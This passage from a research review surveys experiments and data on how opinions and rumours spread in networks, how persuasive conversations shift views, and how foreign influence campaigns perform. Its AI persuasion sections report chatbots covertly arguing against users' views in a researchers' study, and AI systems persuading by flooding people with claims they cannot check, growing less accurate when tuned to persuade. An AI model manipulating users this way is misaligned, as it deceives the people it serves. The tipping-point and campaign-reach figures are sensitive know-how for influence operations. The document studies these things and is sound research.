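The voting game rewards agreement, so it gives little evidence about how people judge whether something is true. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) studied how people make that judgment among 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City.

Seven people at a time tried to guess which of two bags the researchers had chosen. One held five yellow balls and two blue, and the other the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen bag, which matched that bag's majority colour five times out of seven. They then guessed over several rounds, about six on average, and saw all their neighbours' earlier guesses before each new one. Everyone had a map of the network. The villagers could earn just under a day's wage, and the students slightly more than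 a research assistant's hourly pay.

A rational player works out what each guess reveals about the balls that other people saw. A naive player follows the majority of the guesses they can see, including their own. The two behave differently in what the researchers call a clan, a group whose members each have more links inside the group than outside it. Suppose three friends each see the other two and one outsider, and all three happen to draw blue from the mainly yellow bag. If they are naive, each counts at least three blues against at most one yellow in every round, so they never change their minds. A rational friend would realise that the other friends' later guesses only repeat information already counted, while an outsider who keeps guessing yellow may know about other yellow balls.

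| | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Clans that kept a wrong answer when rational players would have changed it | 95% | 30% |
| Cases in which players could work out what most people had drawn, but followed their neighbours to a different guess | 95% | 60% |
| Estimated share of rational learners | 10% | 50% |

These estimates are rough, with a margin of error for the students that runs from about 14% to 86%. The villagers and students differed in other ways besides education, such as the stakes they played for, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, corrected the theory's account of when a rational player should copy a better-informed neighbour, but they found that the experimental estimates still hold.

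Chandrasekhar and colleagues call their naive players DeGroot learners, but these players follow a rule closer to a threshold of one half than to the averaging in the earlier games. A clan can get stuck because players see only yes-or-no guesses, so a neighbour who is 51% sure looks the same as one who is 99% sure. The theory predicts that a large group of naive people would eventually reach the truth if they could pass on exact degrees of belief. Likes and shares on social media are closer to yes-or-no guesses. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority-following on networks from real Indian villages, with 60% of people starting out right, an average of 20–25% ended up stuck on the wrong answer.

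People seem to reason better when they can easily trace where their information comes from. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study of three-person networks in which behaviour was consistent with rational learning. In another study, with four people who could pass on exact numbers, participants counted the same evidence more than once. *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"* describes three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths (2024), who told people how opinion was divided in a group. A Bayesian model predicted how beliefs changed best overall, although simpler rules fitted many individuals better.

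Double counting also limits the benefit of having many contacts. *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019) found that the extra observations in a dense network made guesses more accurate when those observations didn't share a source. This agrees with the simulations, where extra links helped little if everyone was repeating the same source. But none of the learning experiments included anyone trying to deceive the group, so they don't show how quickly people would notice the deception.

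### Hearing it from several people

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested whether reinforcement from several contacts helps a behaviour spread. The 1,528 participants came from health websites, and each had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". When someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. In half of the 12 networks, people's buddies tended to share buddies with one another. In the other half, Centola rewired the links at random, which created shortcuts across the network but removed most of this overlap.

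The forum reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. If every contact had the same effect, the shortcuts in the random networks should have made it spread faster there. People were more likely to register after two messages than after one, and a third message added a smaller increase. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one message ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

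The result supports complex contagion, but not a strict threshold of two, because a single message was enough for some people. It also doesn't show that the messages had to come from different people. Each buddy sent only one message, so anyone who received two had heard from two people. Testing whether a second persona has more effect than a repeated message from the first would require an experiment that varies the number of messages and the number of senders separately.

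Joining a forum is also quite different from believing a false story. Joining takes almost no effort, and Centola expects people to need more reinforcement for harder changes, such as starting a diet. Participants who had joined supplied the forum's new content, so people may have waited for others because an empty forum is useless. A rumour doesn't become more useful as more people share it, although it may become more credible.

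### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a committed minority has to be to overturn what everyone else does. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

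In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to make most of the others switch.

A simple model fits this well. Each player uses the name that was most common among their last 12 or so partners. If 15% of the group is committed and nobody else has switched, a player will find the new name in the majority about 0.07% of the time. At 25%, this rises to about 1.4%. Each person who switches makes it more likely that others will. In the model, the tipping point for large groups is 24.3%.

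Centola and colleagues stress that the figure isn't a constant of human behaviour. It rises with the number of past partners that people remember, and the simulations in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) produce the same pattern. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* reports estimates from other studies of 10% to 40%, and as little as 0.3% for some changes in English and Spanish usage.

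The task may matter even more than memory. Stewart and colleagues' bots also made up a quarter of their groups, but they barely changed the vote. People in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another and lost money whenever they failed to match, whereas voters earned four times as much if their own side won. People who see a false story about a vaccine or an election already have a preference, so the voting game is probably the better guide to how they will respond. When Centola and colleagues gave the players in their model a bias towards the old name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but the bias didn't make anyone refuse to switch on principle.

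A government can't supply a quarter of a foreign public, but it needs only six fake accounts to make up a quarter of a 24-member chat group. Centola and colleagues suggest that their results may apply to the Chinese government's paid commenters, who try to change the tone of online discussions. That seems plausible for habits, such as which words people use or which subjects they avoid, but more doubtful for beliefs that people would defend.

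### What one persuasive conversation does

Most models assume how much a message changes the recipient's opinion, but large experiments on persuasion now measure it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in online surveys rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift compared with a non-political chat.

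| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found in experiments with almost 77,000 people that training and prompting AI systems to be more persuasive made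 them less accurate. The basic adoption rules oddly contain no variable for truth, and these findings give some support to that omission.

How much a chatbot shifts people's views depends heavily on the subject. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarises experiments from recent elections, in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements in tests from 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Scientific American reports that the largest shift in that research was on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, and that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. A model that gives a campaigner the same weight on every issue does not capture this variation.

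Most of the effect also fades. When the 2026 researchers recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

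### When nobody has to listen

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned people to a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

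The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for those who never received the assigned argument roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The rest of the gap is probably because passing mentions are less persuasive. The sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive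 messages as those who gave it the fewest openings, but the effect on them was no larger.

Pushing harder would have its own drawback. Even with this restrained approach, participants were somewhat more likely to say the assistant was biased, and less willing to keep using it, although their actual use didn't measurably fall.

The experiment may understate the reach of a social media campaign, because a chatbot has to wait for a suitable moment in a conversation, while a troll's post can appear in a feed uninvited. But people can scroll past the post, and few would spend 14 minutes discussing it. A modeller who takes the effect of a message from a survey experiment should therefore multiply that effect by the probability that someone will engage with the message.

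### Which rules fit which opinions

Threshold rules fit best when people gain by matching others, as they do with names and other conventions. On yes-or-no questions of fact, many people follow the majority of those they can see, but the Mexican students' results suggest a model should also include some rational learners.

The seeding games assume that people never give up a belief. This suits one-off acts, such as registering for a forum or giving money, but not conventions. In the naming groups with too few confederates, everyone who switched eventually switched back. The assumption suits opinions on policy even less, since most of the measured effect disappears within months.

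Averaging describes those opinions better, at least over a single conversation. If someone at 40 on the 100-point scale talks to an AI that argues for 100, a shift of 13 points corresponds to a weight of about 0.22 for the AI's position. The 2 points that remain months later correspond to a weight of about 0.03. In Rajabi and colleagues' simulation, every meeting with a campaigner moved people halfway to the campaigner's opinion.

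The Friedkin–Johnsen rule predicts this fading, because people's anchors pull them back. But plain DeGroot averaging could also produce it, because the experimenters persuaded scattered individuals, whose friends presumably still held their old views and could have persuaded them to change back. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by persuading whole groups of friends at once. If people have anchors, they will still drift back, but if they only average, the friends will help keep one another persuaded. The answer matters for the theory because a tiny budget can eventually win over everyone only if people have no anchors.

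The evidence on bounded confidence is mixed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, so many were clearly willing to move towards a view they had rejected. Yet averaging predicts that people who disagree most will move furthest, and Velez and colleagues found that those with stronger views moved, if anything, slightly less. People may still choose to listen only to those whose views are close enough to their own, but an experiment with assigned conversations can't detect this.

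## Fitting the models to platform records

Platforms record who follows whom, when each account posted, and what it reshared. Researchers can use these records to study what people do on their own, outside experiments in which researchers choose the messages. To recover an adoption rule from the records, they often compare how likely people are to share something after one, two or more of their contacts have shared it. Suppose 1,000 people see one friend use a hashtag, and 20 of them start using it too. If 400 of the others then see a second friend use it and 16 of them join in, the adoption rate has risen from 2% to 4%. Complex contagion could produce this rise, but other processes can produce the same numbers.

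### Friends who would have acted alike anyway

Suppose half of a population distrusts the government, and 80% of pairs of friends have the same attitude. Each distrustful person has a 40% chance of sharing a rumour, nobody else shares it, and nobody influences anybody. Someone whose friend shared the rumour still has a 32% chance of sharing it, compared with 17% for someone whose friend didn't. A researcher who can't see who distrusts the government could easily conclude that the rumour is contagious.

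Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that if a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, homophily and influence can produce the same records. More data of the same kind would not separate the two. That requires strong assumptions or good measurements of the trait. The paper's example is the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, because they became friends through a love of roller coasters, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling down. Restraining Joey would keep Ian on the bridge only in the first case. Similarly, suspending an account that spreads a rumour makes its followers share less only if the account was influencing them.

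The collapsing bridge is an example of what *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding, in which friends are exposed to the same outside cause. A campaign can be that cause. If it aims advertisements at retired soldiers in one town, friends there may start repeating its slogan at about the same time, even if none of them picked it up from the others.

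One proposed test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey presumably influences Ian more than Ian influences Joey, so a difference between the two directions should reveal influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people 5,000 times, with homophily but no influence. The difference still pointed towards influence in about 77% of the runs, partly because the simulated people preferred to name friends with middling values of a hidden trait, so the people named differed systematically from those who named them.

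Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take copying for a shared preference. Shalizi and Thomas assigned each member of two simulated communities a choice at random, then let people copy their neighbours, much as in the voter rule. One choice became associated with one community, and later in the same run the association reversed. A rumour that seems to appeal to a certain kind of voter may just have happened to spread among those voters.

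### People who check their feeds only occasionally

Sam, Tess and Uma are all friends. Sam starts using a new hashtag unprompted, and Tess and Uma will each use it once they see that one friend has. The first of them to log in sees Sam's post and uses the hashtag. By the time the other logs in, two of her friends have used it, so from the records she seems to have needed two.

Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* that the usual method of measuring adoption thresholds can badly distort them. The method takes a person's threshold to be the number of contacts who had adopted when that person did, which can overstate the true threshold but never understate it. In one simulation, everyone needed 20% of their neighbours to adopt first, but the method recorded about a tenth of people as needing all of them.

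Detailed records can at least narrow the range of possible thresholds. If someone tweeted without the hashtag when two friends had used it, then used it after five had, their threshold is three, four or five. Berry and colleagues applied this reasoning to 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users, assuming that people check their feeds whenever they tweet. About a fifth of adoptions had an uncertain threshold. When the researchers used the top of each range, a second exposure seemed to make adoption more likely for nearly every hashtag. When they used the bottom, it seemed to make adoption less likely for 19 of the 50, including #ferguson and #kony2012. Uncertainty was greatest where adopters were closely connected, which is also where complex contagion should spread best.

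To address this problem, Berry and colleagues fit a model only to people whose thresholds are certain, then use it to estimate everyone else's. In simulations, this cut the typical error from 3–8 times the unavoidable minimum to 1.1–1.4 times. However, the thresholds in those simulations depended on a trait the researchers could observe. Experimenters can avoid the problem altogether by controlling how many adopting friends each person sees.

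An analyst who overestimates thresholds may wrongly conclude that a false story needs many personas behind it, when one would do.

### Different rules, same cascade

The shape of a cascade might also contain information about the rule. A cascade is a tree that links each sharer to the person they got the story from. If three people share a story, the tree is either a chain, in which A passes it to B and B to C, or a fork, in which A passes it to both B and C. In a very large audience, half of all three-person cascades are chains if sharers keep spreading the story at a steady rate until they lose interest at a random moment, and two thirds are chains if each sharer instead gets a single chance to persuade each contact.

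A single chain is therefore very little evidence about the rule, although a few hundred three-person cascades could distinguish these two rules. Even many such cascades would not show how infectious the story is, because under either rule the proportion that are chains is the same for a dull story and a gripping one. Juul makes the general point in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* that under these two models, infectiousness affects how large cascades become but not the shape of cascades of a given size.

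In 2018, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral reported that false stories on Twitter spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. Bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they contain, so *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) compared true and false stories whose cascades were the same size. Nearly all of the structural differences disappeared. Differences between cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions remained after the same matching, so the method can detect structural differences when they exist.

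False stories produced larger cascades, which is consistent with their spreading by much the same process as true ones but more infectiously. Stanford University (2021) gives the example of a true and a false story that each reached 100 people and spread in indistinguishable patterns. If false stories had typically travelled through long chains, platforms could have targeted those chains with warnings.

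The cascade trees are partly guesswork. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) explain that Twitter and Bluesky credit every reshare to the original poster, even if the person who reshared it saw it through someone else. Researchers have to guess the missing links, for instance by assuming that people saw the post through a recent or popular sharer. DeVerna and colleagues ranked users by influence in these reconstructions and in the raw data. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky. An operator who chose targets from the raw Twitter data would therefore pick very different people from one who used a reconstruction, and neither could check which ranking was right.

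DeVerna and colleagues also found that these guesses drastically changed the shapes of the true and false news cascades in the 2018 data. This weakens the finding that true and false cascades of equal size have the same shape, because Vosoughi and colleagues' reconstruction method could have hidden a real difference. The finding that false stories had larger cascades is safer, since counting sharers doesn't require knowing who got the story from whom.

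Other researchers use more than the tree. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) shows that simple contagion, thresholds and group effects leave different patterns of correlation. When the network is known, these patterns can be enough to classify a single spread. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) accounts for the possibility that people follow different rules during the same spread.

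### Sharing without believing

Suppose 1,000 people see a false story and 200 of them believe it. If 5% of the believers share it, and 2% of the others share it to mock it or warn their friends, the platform records 26 shares, 10 by believers and 16 by people who know the story is false. The other 190 believers do not appear in the records. If a fact-check then stops the mockery and warnings but convinces none of the believers, shares fall by more than half while belief stays the same.

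One approach is to treat posts as noisy evidence of opinions. *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales, 2023) does this with a version of the bounded confidence model in which someone with an opinion of 0.7 posts content supporting the claim 70% of the time and opposing it 30% of the time. This allows for some inconsistency but still assumes that people post what they believe on average, so someone who is always sarcastic would appear to be a firm believer. The paper also points out that retweets and likes show support, while disagreement is much harder to observe. That makes it hard to measure the difference in opinion at which people stop listening to each other.

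### Recovering parameters from synthetic data

Even with perfect records, a researcher has to estimate the rule's parameters. Suppose pairs of people whose opinions are 0.1 and 0.2 apart influence each other, but a pair 0.4 apart doesn't. Under bounded confidence, the distance ε must be at least 0.2 and less than 0.4, and more pairs would narrow the range. Likelihood methods extend this idea by choosing the parameters that make the observed record most probable. The older approach is to run the simulation with many sets of parameters and keep those that produce summary statistics closest to the data's.

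To compare likelihood estimation with simulation matching, researchers generate data with known parameters and then try to recover them. When every opinion and interaction was visible, Lenti and colleagues found that nine in ten likelihood estimates of ε were within 22% of the true value, while nine in ten simulation-matching estimates were within 89%. *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models* (Lenti, Silvestri and De Francisci Morales, 2024) later used a related method to recover the individual roles of 200 agents and the distances at which agents listen to or recoil from one another.

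How far people's opinions move in each meeting is harder to estimate than ε. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) knew everyone's starting opinion, who met whom, and which meetings changed opinions, which is much more information than real platforms provide. They recovered ε almost exactly but overestimated the size of the moves by 10–15%, even with long records. This is probably because only meetings that change opinions contain information about the size of the moves, and such meetings are more common when people move further. When the researchers estimated both parameters together, some quite different combinations fitted almost equally well.

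Platform records also don't show what people paid attention to. Suppose Mia is at 0.4 and has friends at 0, 0 and 0.6. She reads only the post by the friend at 0.6 and moves to 0.5. In a model that assumes she listened to all three, she appears to have been pushed away from their average of 0.2. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead treats which friend a person pays attention to, and whether they respond at all, as unknowns to estimate. In synthetic data where people ignored half of what they saw, failing to account for this roughly halved the estimated strength of influence.

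Thompson and colleagues then fitted rules to 15 real datasets from laboratory games, the US Congress, social media and a prediction market. Allowing for attention improved predictions on 14 of them, usually by far more than the choice of influence rule did. In eight datasets, their full model also reversed the conclusion about whether a DeGroot-style linear rule was good enough, sometimes in the rule's favour and sometimes against it. For political opinions on the Russian network VKontakte, no influence rule predicted meaningfully better than a random walk, which includes no influence from other people.

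### What would count as validation

Testing a model on data it was not fitted to is a good start, but the result depends on which data are held out and which are removed. Thompson and colleagues predicted the behaviour of people they had left out of the fitting, not what would happen later. They also followed the common practice of removing every case in which an opinion didn't change, which was more than half of the cases in some datasets. Their scores therefore measure how well a rule predicts the changes people make, not how well it predicts whether they will change.

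Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, set a stricter test. They fitted four models to early waves of a survey, then used each later wave to predict the next one. They compared each model with the simplest possible forecast, which is that nothing will change:

score = 1 − (model's error / error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect model scores 1. If the no-change forecast is off by 2 points and the model by 1.5, the model scores 0.25, and if the model is off by 3, it scores −0.5. The models generally did well on simulated data in which opinions changed enough, but they failed to predict the European Social Survey. Most of them had "frozen" during fitting, which means the best-fitting parameters stopped opinions from changing. In a bounded confidence model, setting ε close to zero does this because agents then stop influencing each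 other.

This is a serious failure, although the test is hard. Each round of the survey samples different people, and national opinion may shift because of events that none of the models include. When opinions barely move, random variation can also make the true rule look less accurate than a forecast of no change. One of the four models was less accurate than the no-change forecast in 72% of runs, even on data it had generated itself and with exactly the right parameters.

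Some researchers now build models from data instead of starting with a standard rule. *D-MODD* (2026) measures how likely users of a large social network are to change their opinion, given their current one, and builds a model from those probabilities. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (2026) takes a similar approach with a year of social media data and finds that people's tendency to keep their current opinion is essential. This persistence slows change, but unlike an anchor, it doesn't pull people back to their initial opinion.

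*Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (Vendeville, 2025) comes closest to a successful campaign model on platform data. Its voter model with stubborn agents closely matched the political leanings of Twitter users during the 2017 French presidential election. But it matched existing opinions rather than forecasting later ones. If people mostly follow accounts they already agree with, a model can infer their leanings from their contacts even if nobody has influenced them.

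A model of competing campaigns would have to forecast what happens when a campaign changes. Suppose a platform is about to remove one side's fake accounts while the other side keeps posting. Before the removal, the modeller fixes the rule and its parameters and publishes a forecast. Under DeGroot averaging without anchors, opinions should eventually reach the remaining campaigner's position, while under Friedkin–Johnsen they should stop partway. The forecast would have to be more accurate than a forecast of no change, and more accurate than a model in which friends resemble each other but don't influence each other. It would also have to predict both what people share and how they answer survey questions.

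None of these studies tests a model of competing campaigns this way. Stewart and colleagues' model of their voting game came closer, but it predicted only how voters behaved in the laboratory.

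## Measured reach and effects of real campaigns

One of the most detailed studies of a real campaign is about the 2016 US presidential election. Before the vote, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. US investigators concluded that the IRA wanted to help Donald Trump and polarise the electorate.

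In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed these users several times between April 2016 and the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected about 1.2 billion posts, everything posted in the eight months before the election by the accounts these users followed, and searched them for accounts that Twitter had traced to the IRA. They counted a post as an exposure if it could have appeared in a user's timeline, whether or not the user read it.

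### Who could have seen the 2016 campaign

Exposure was extremely uneven. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the study's totals.

| Respondents | Share of all exposures to the IRA | Posts per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% (15 people) | 70% | about 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 28% | about 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 2% | about 10 |

Exposure to political content on Twitter is always somewhat concentrated, but much less than this. The most exposed 1% of users accounted for 24% of exposures to national news media and 37% of exposures to politicians.

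Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one IRA post on Twitter. Most of them would have seen a handful in eight months of election news. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' timelines contained an average of four IRA posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures to IRA posts as Democrats or independents. Most of them would presumably have voted for Trump anyway, and a campaigner in Bastopcu and colleagues' model spends little or nothing on people who already agree. But the IRA may not have targeted them, because by election day at least three quarters of exposures came from reshares by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed.

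### What the data could rule out

Eady and colleagues measured how each person's views on eight policy issues and general ideology changed between April and late October. They also tracked how far apart people thought Trump and Hillary Clinton were on the same nine questions, then checked whether people with more exposure had changed more.

They found no meaningful relationship. The estimates were about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation, and for 17 of the 18 outcomes the data ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2. That limit is fairly loose. It excludes an effect as large as that of the single open chatbot conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment, but their eight weeks of hidden persuasion had an effect only about a sixth the size of the limit, which was too small for this survey to detect.

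The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. This range applies only to Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of American adults. Even if every extra Trump voter had come from Clinton, which counts twice in the margin, a rise of 0.78 points among Twitter users would have changed the margin among all adults by about a third of a point. Clinton needed Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania to win, and Trump led Wisconsin by 0.77 points. An effect of a third of a point could have decided the election only if it was concentrated in those three states, and a national sample of this size can't show whether it was.

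The comparison is also observational. Tracking the same people over time removes the influence of anything about them that has a constant effect, but not of other things that changed their minds during the campaign. And because the estimates depend mostly on heavily exposed Republicans, who could not move much further towards Trump, they don't measure how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

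Bail and colleagues (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion using a different measure, whether people had interacted with IRA accounts. According to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, they surveyed Twitter users in autumn 2017 and found no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. They suggested that people who came across the IRA's content were already polarised. Eady and colleagues point out that these data cover one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. A working paper on users whom IRA bots had contacted found changes in how often they tweeted and in the tone of their tweets, but the paper describes this result as correlational.

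The two null results support each other, though not as strongly as two experiments would. Both are about Twitter, and in both the people who saw the most campaign content were the least likely to change.

### What these studies leave out

Neither study covers the 126 million Facebook users who, the company estimated, could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years, or the hacked emails that Russia released in 2016. *Secondary Infektion*, an investigation of another long-running Russian operation, describes in its chapter *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* how that operation used genuine leaked documents about British trade. It concludes that real leaks can have far more impact than social media posts. Such leaks are also harder to counter, because a platform can remove a fake account but has no good reason to remove reporting on authentic documents that the public may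 want to read.

An average can also hide an effect on a small group. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of voters, and a campaign persuades one in 50 of them to stay at home. That removes 0.1% of the electorate, which might decide a very close state but would be too small to detect in a survey of 1,500 people.

Eady and colleagues suggest instead that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Years of debate about whether Russia had elected Trump may have reduced trust in elections, and perhaps made people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Eady and colleagues didn't test this, and it would be hard to separate the IRA's contribution from that of the American politicians and journalists who debated it. An experiment could test part of it by telling some people about a foreign campaign and measuring whether they trust the next election result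 less.

### Recent operations

Most evidence on more recent campaigns comes from leaks or from organisations that try to stop them. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China and left the rest unattributed. AI companies can see what operators ask their chatbots to produce. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators in Russia promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank. Budgets are known mainly from leaks. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) analyses 1,431 pages of internal documents from a Russian network called the Company,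 which works mostly in Africa and Latin America.

| Operation | Scale | Reach and engagement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Company, 2024 | Nearly $7.3 million in ten months, about 100 staff | 1.7 million people for a forged letter in Namibia, by its own estimate | Peruchon and colleagues |
| Operation Overload, 2025 | More than 700 videos | Almost all resharing by its own accounts | EEAS |
| Portal Kombat, 2025 | About 10,000 articles a day on 101 websites | No meaningful engagement from real users | EEAS |
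| Storm-1516, 2025 | 453 websites in five new networks | 5,000 to 4 million views per item, some entry into real debates | EEAS |
| Two China-based campaigns on AI and tariffs | Batches of short comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | OpenAI |
| International Burke Institute, 2025–26 | A website and a dozen linked Telegram channels | Low views, with 10,000–20,000 followers for most of the channels | OpenAI |

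Most of these operations produced a lot of content but reached few people. EEAS thought only Storm-1516 could draw real engagement. It paid influencers who already had an audience to spread its stories. But EEAS also writes that Storm-1516's AI videos were easy to recognise as fake and had little impact. Four million views may represent far fewer people, since operators can buy views.

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. OpenAI put the Chinese campaigns in Category One (one platform, no spread) and the Burke Institute at the low end of Category Three (several platforms, some signs of a real audience). The scale does not measure whether the content changed anyone's mind.

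AI has clearly made disinformation easier to produce. EEAS found AI in 147 incidents in 2025, up from 41 the year before. Operators used it to write comments, translate articles, clone voices and draw cartoons. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that they typically combine it with older tools such as websites and fake accounts. These uses have little in common with the experiments in which AI changed people's minds. Participants in those experiments agreed to a 15-minute conversation, while the operators in OpenAI's reports mostly used chatbots to write short posts for accounts with hardly any followers.

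The content wasn't always false. One of the Chinese campaigns blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and linked to real news stories about power prices. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people see a campaign against data centres, but that would give it a reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach, and it reported almost none.

These sources may still underestimate what such campaigns achieve, because clumsy operations are easier to detect. Their coverage is also incomplete. In EEAS's data, 88% of the recorded content was on X, partly because X makes its data easier to obtain than most large platforms do. A campaign that worked through private messages or well-paid local journalists might not appear at all.

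### Moldova's 2025 election

EEAS accuses Russia of trying to influence six elections in 2025, including Moldova's parliamentary election in September. It recorded 94 incidents aimed at Moldova that year, more than at any other country except Ukraine and France. They followed a pattern that EEAS had seen in earlier elections. Months before the vote, false stories accused President Maia Sandu and her allies of corruption and sexual crimes. During the campaign, the focus moved to domestic quarrels and claims that war with Russia was imminent. In the final weeks, the operators attacked the integrity of the vote, and Storm-1516 filmed polling stations for its videos. TikTok removed more than 13,000 fake accounts that were discrediting the government and promoting the opposition.

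This is good evidence that someone organised a large campaign against the government. The evidence that the Russian state directed all of it is weaker, because much of the activity came from Storm-1516 and Operation Overload, which EEAS classes as aligned with Russia but has not formally attributed.

There is even less evidence about the voters. EEAS gives no estimate of how many Moldovans saw the stories, believed them or voted differently because of them. Much of the material was in Western European languages rather than Romanian or Russian, and EEAS thinks the operators also wanted to damage Moldova's reputation elsewhere in Europe. Sandu's party kept its majority, but it might have won by more without the campaign. A panel of voters recruited months before the election, like Eady and colleagues', could have narrowed the range of possible effects.

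### Goals other than average opinion

Most games in this field reward a campaigner for moving average opinion or winning adopters. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian PR firm under US, UK and EU sanctions, describe other aims. According to Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, one planning document proposes to deepen conflicts within Western elites, provoke protests and avoid openly pro-Russian messages.

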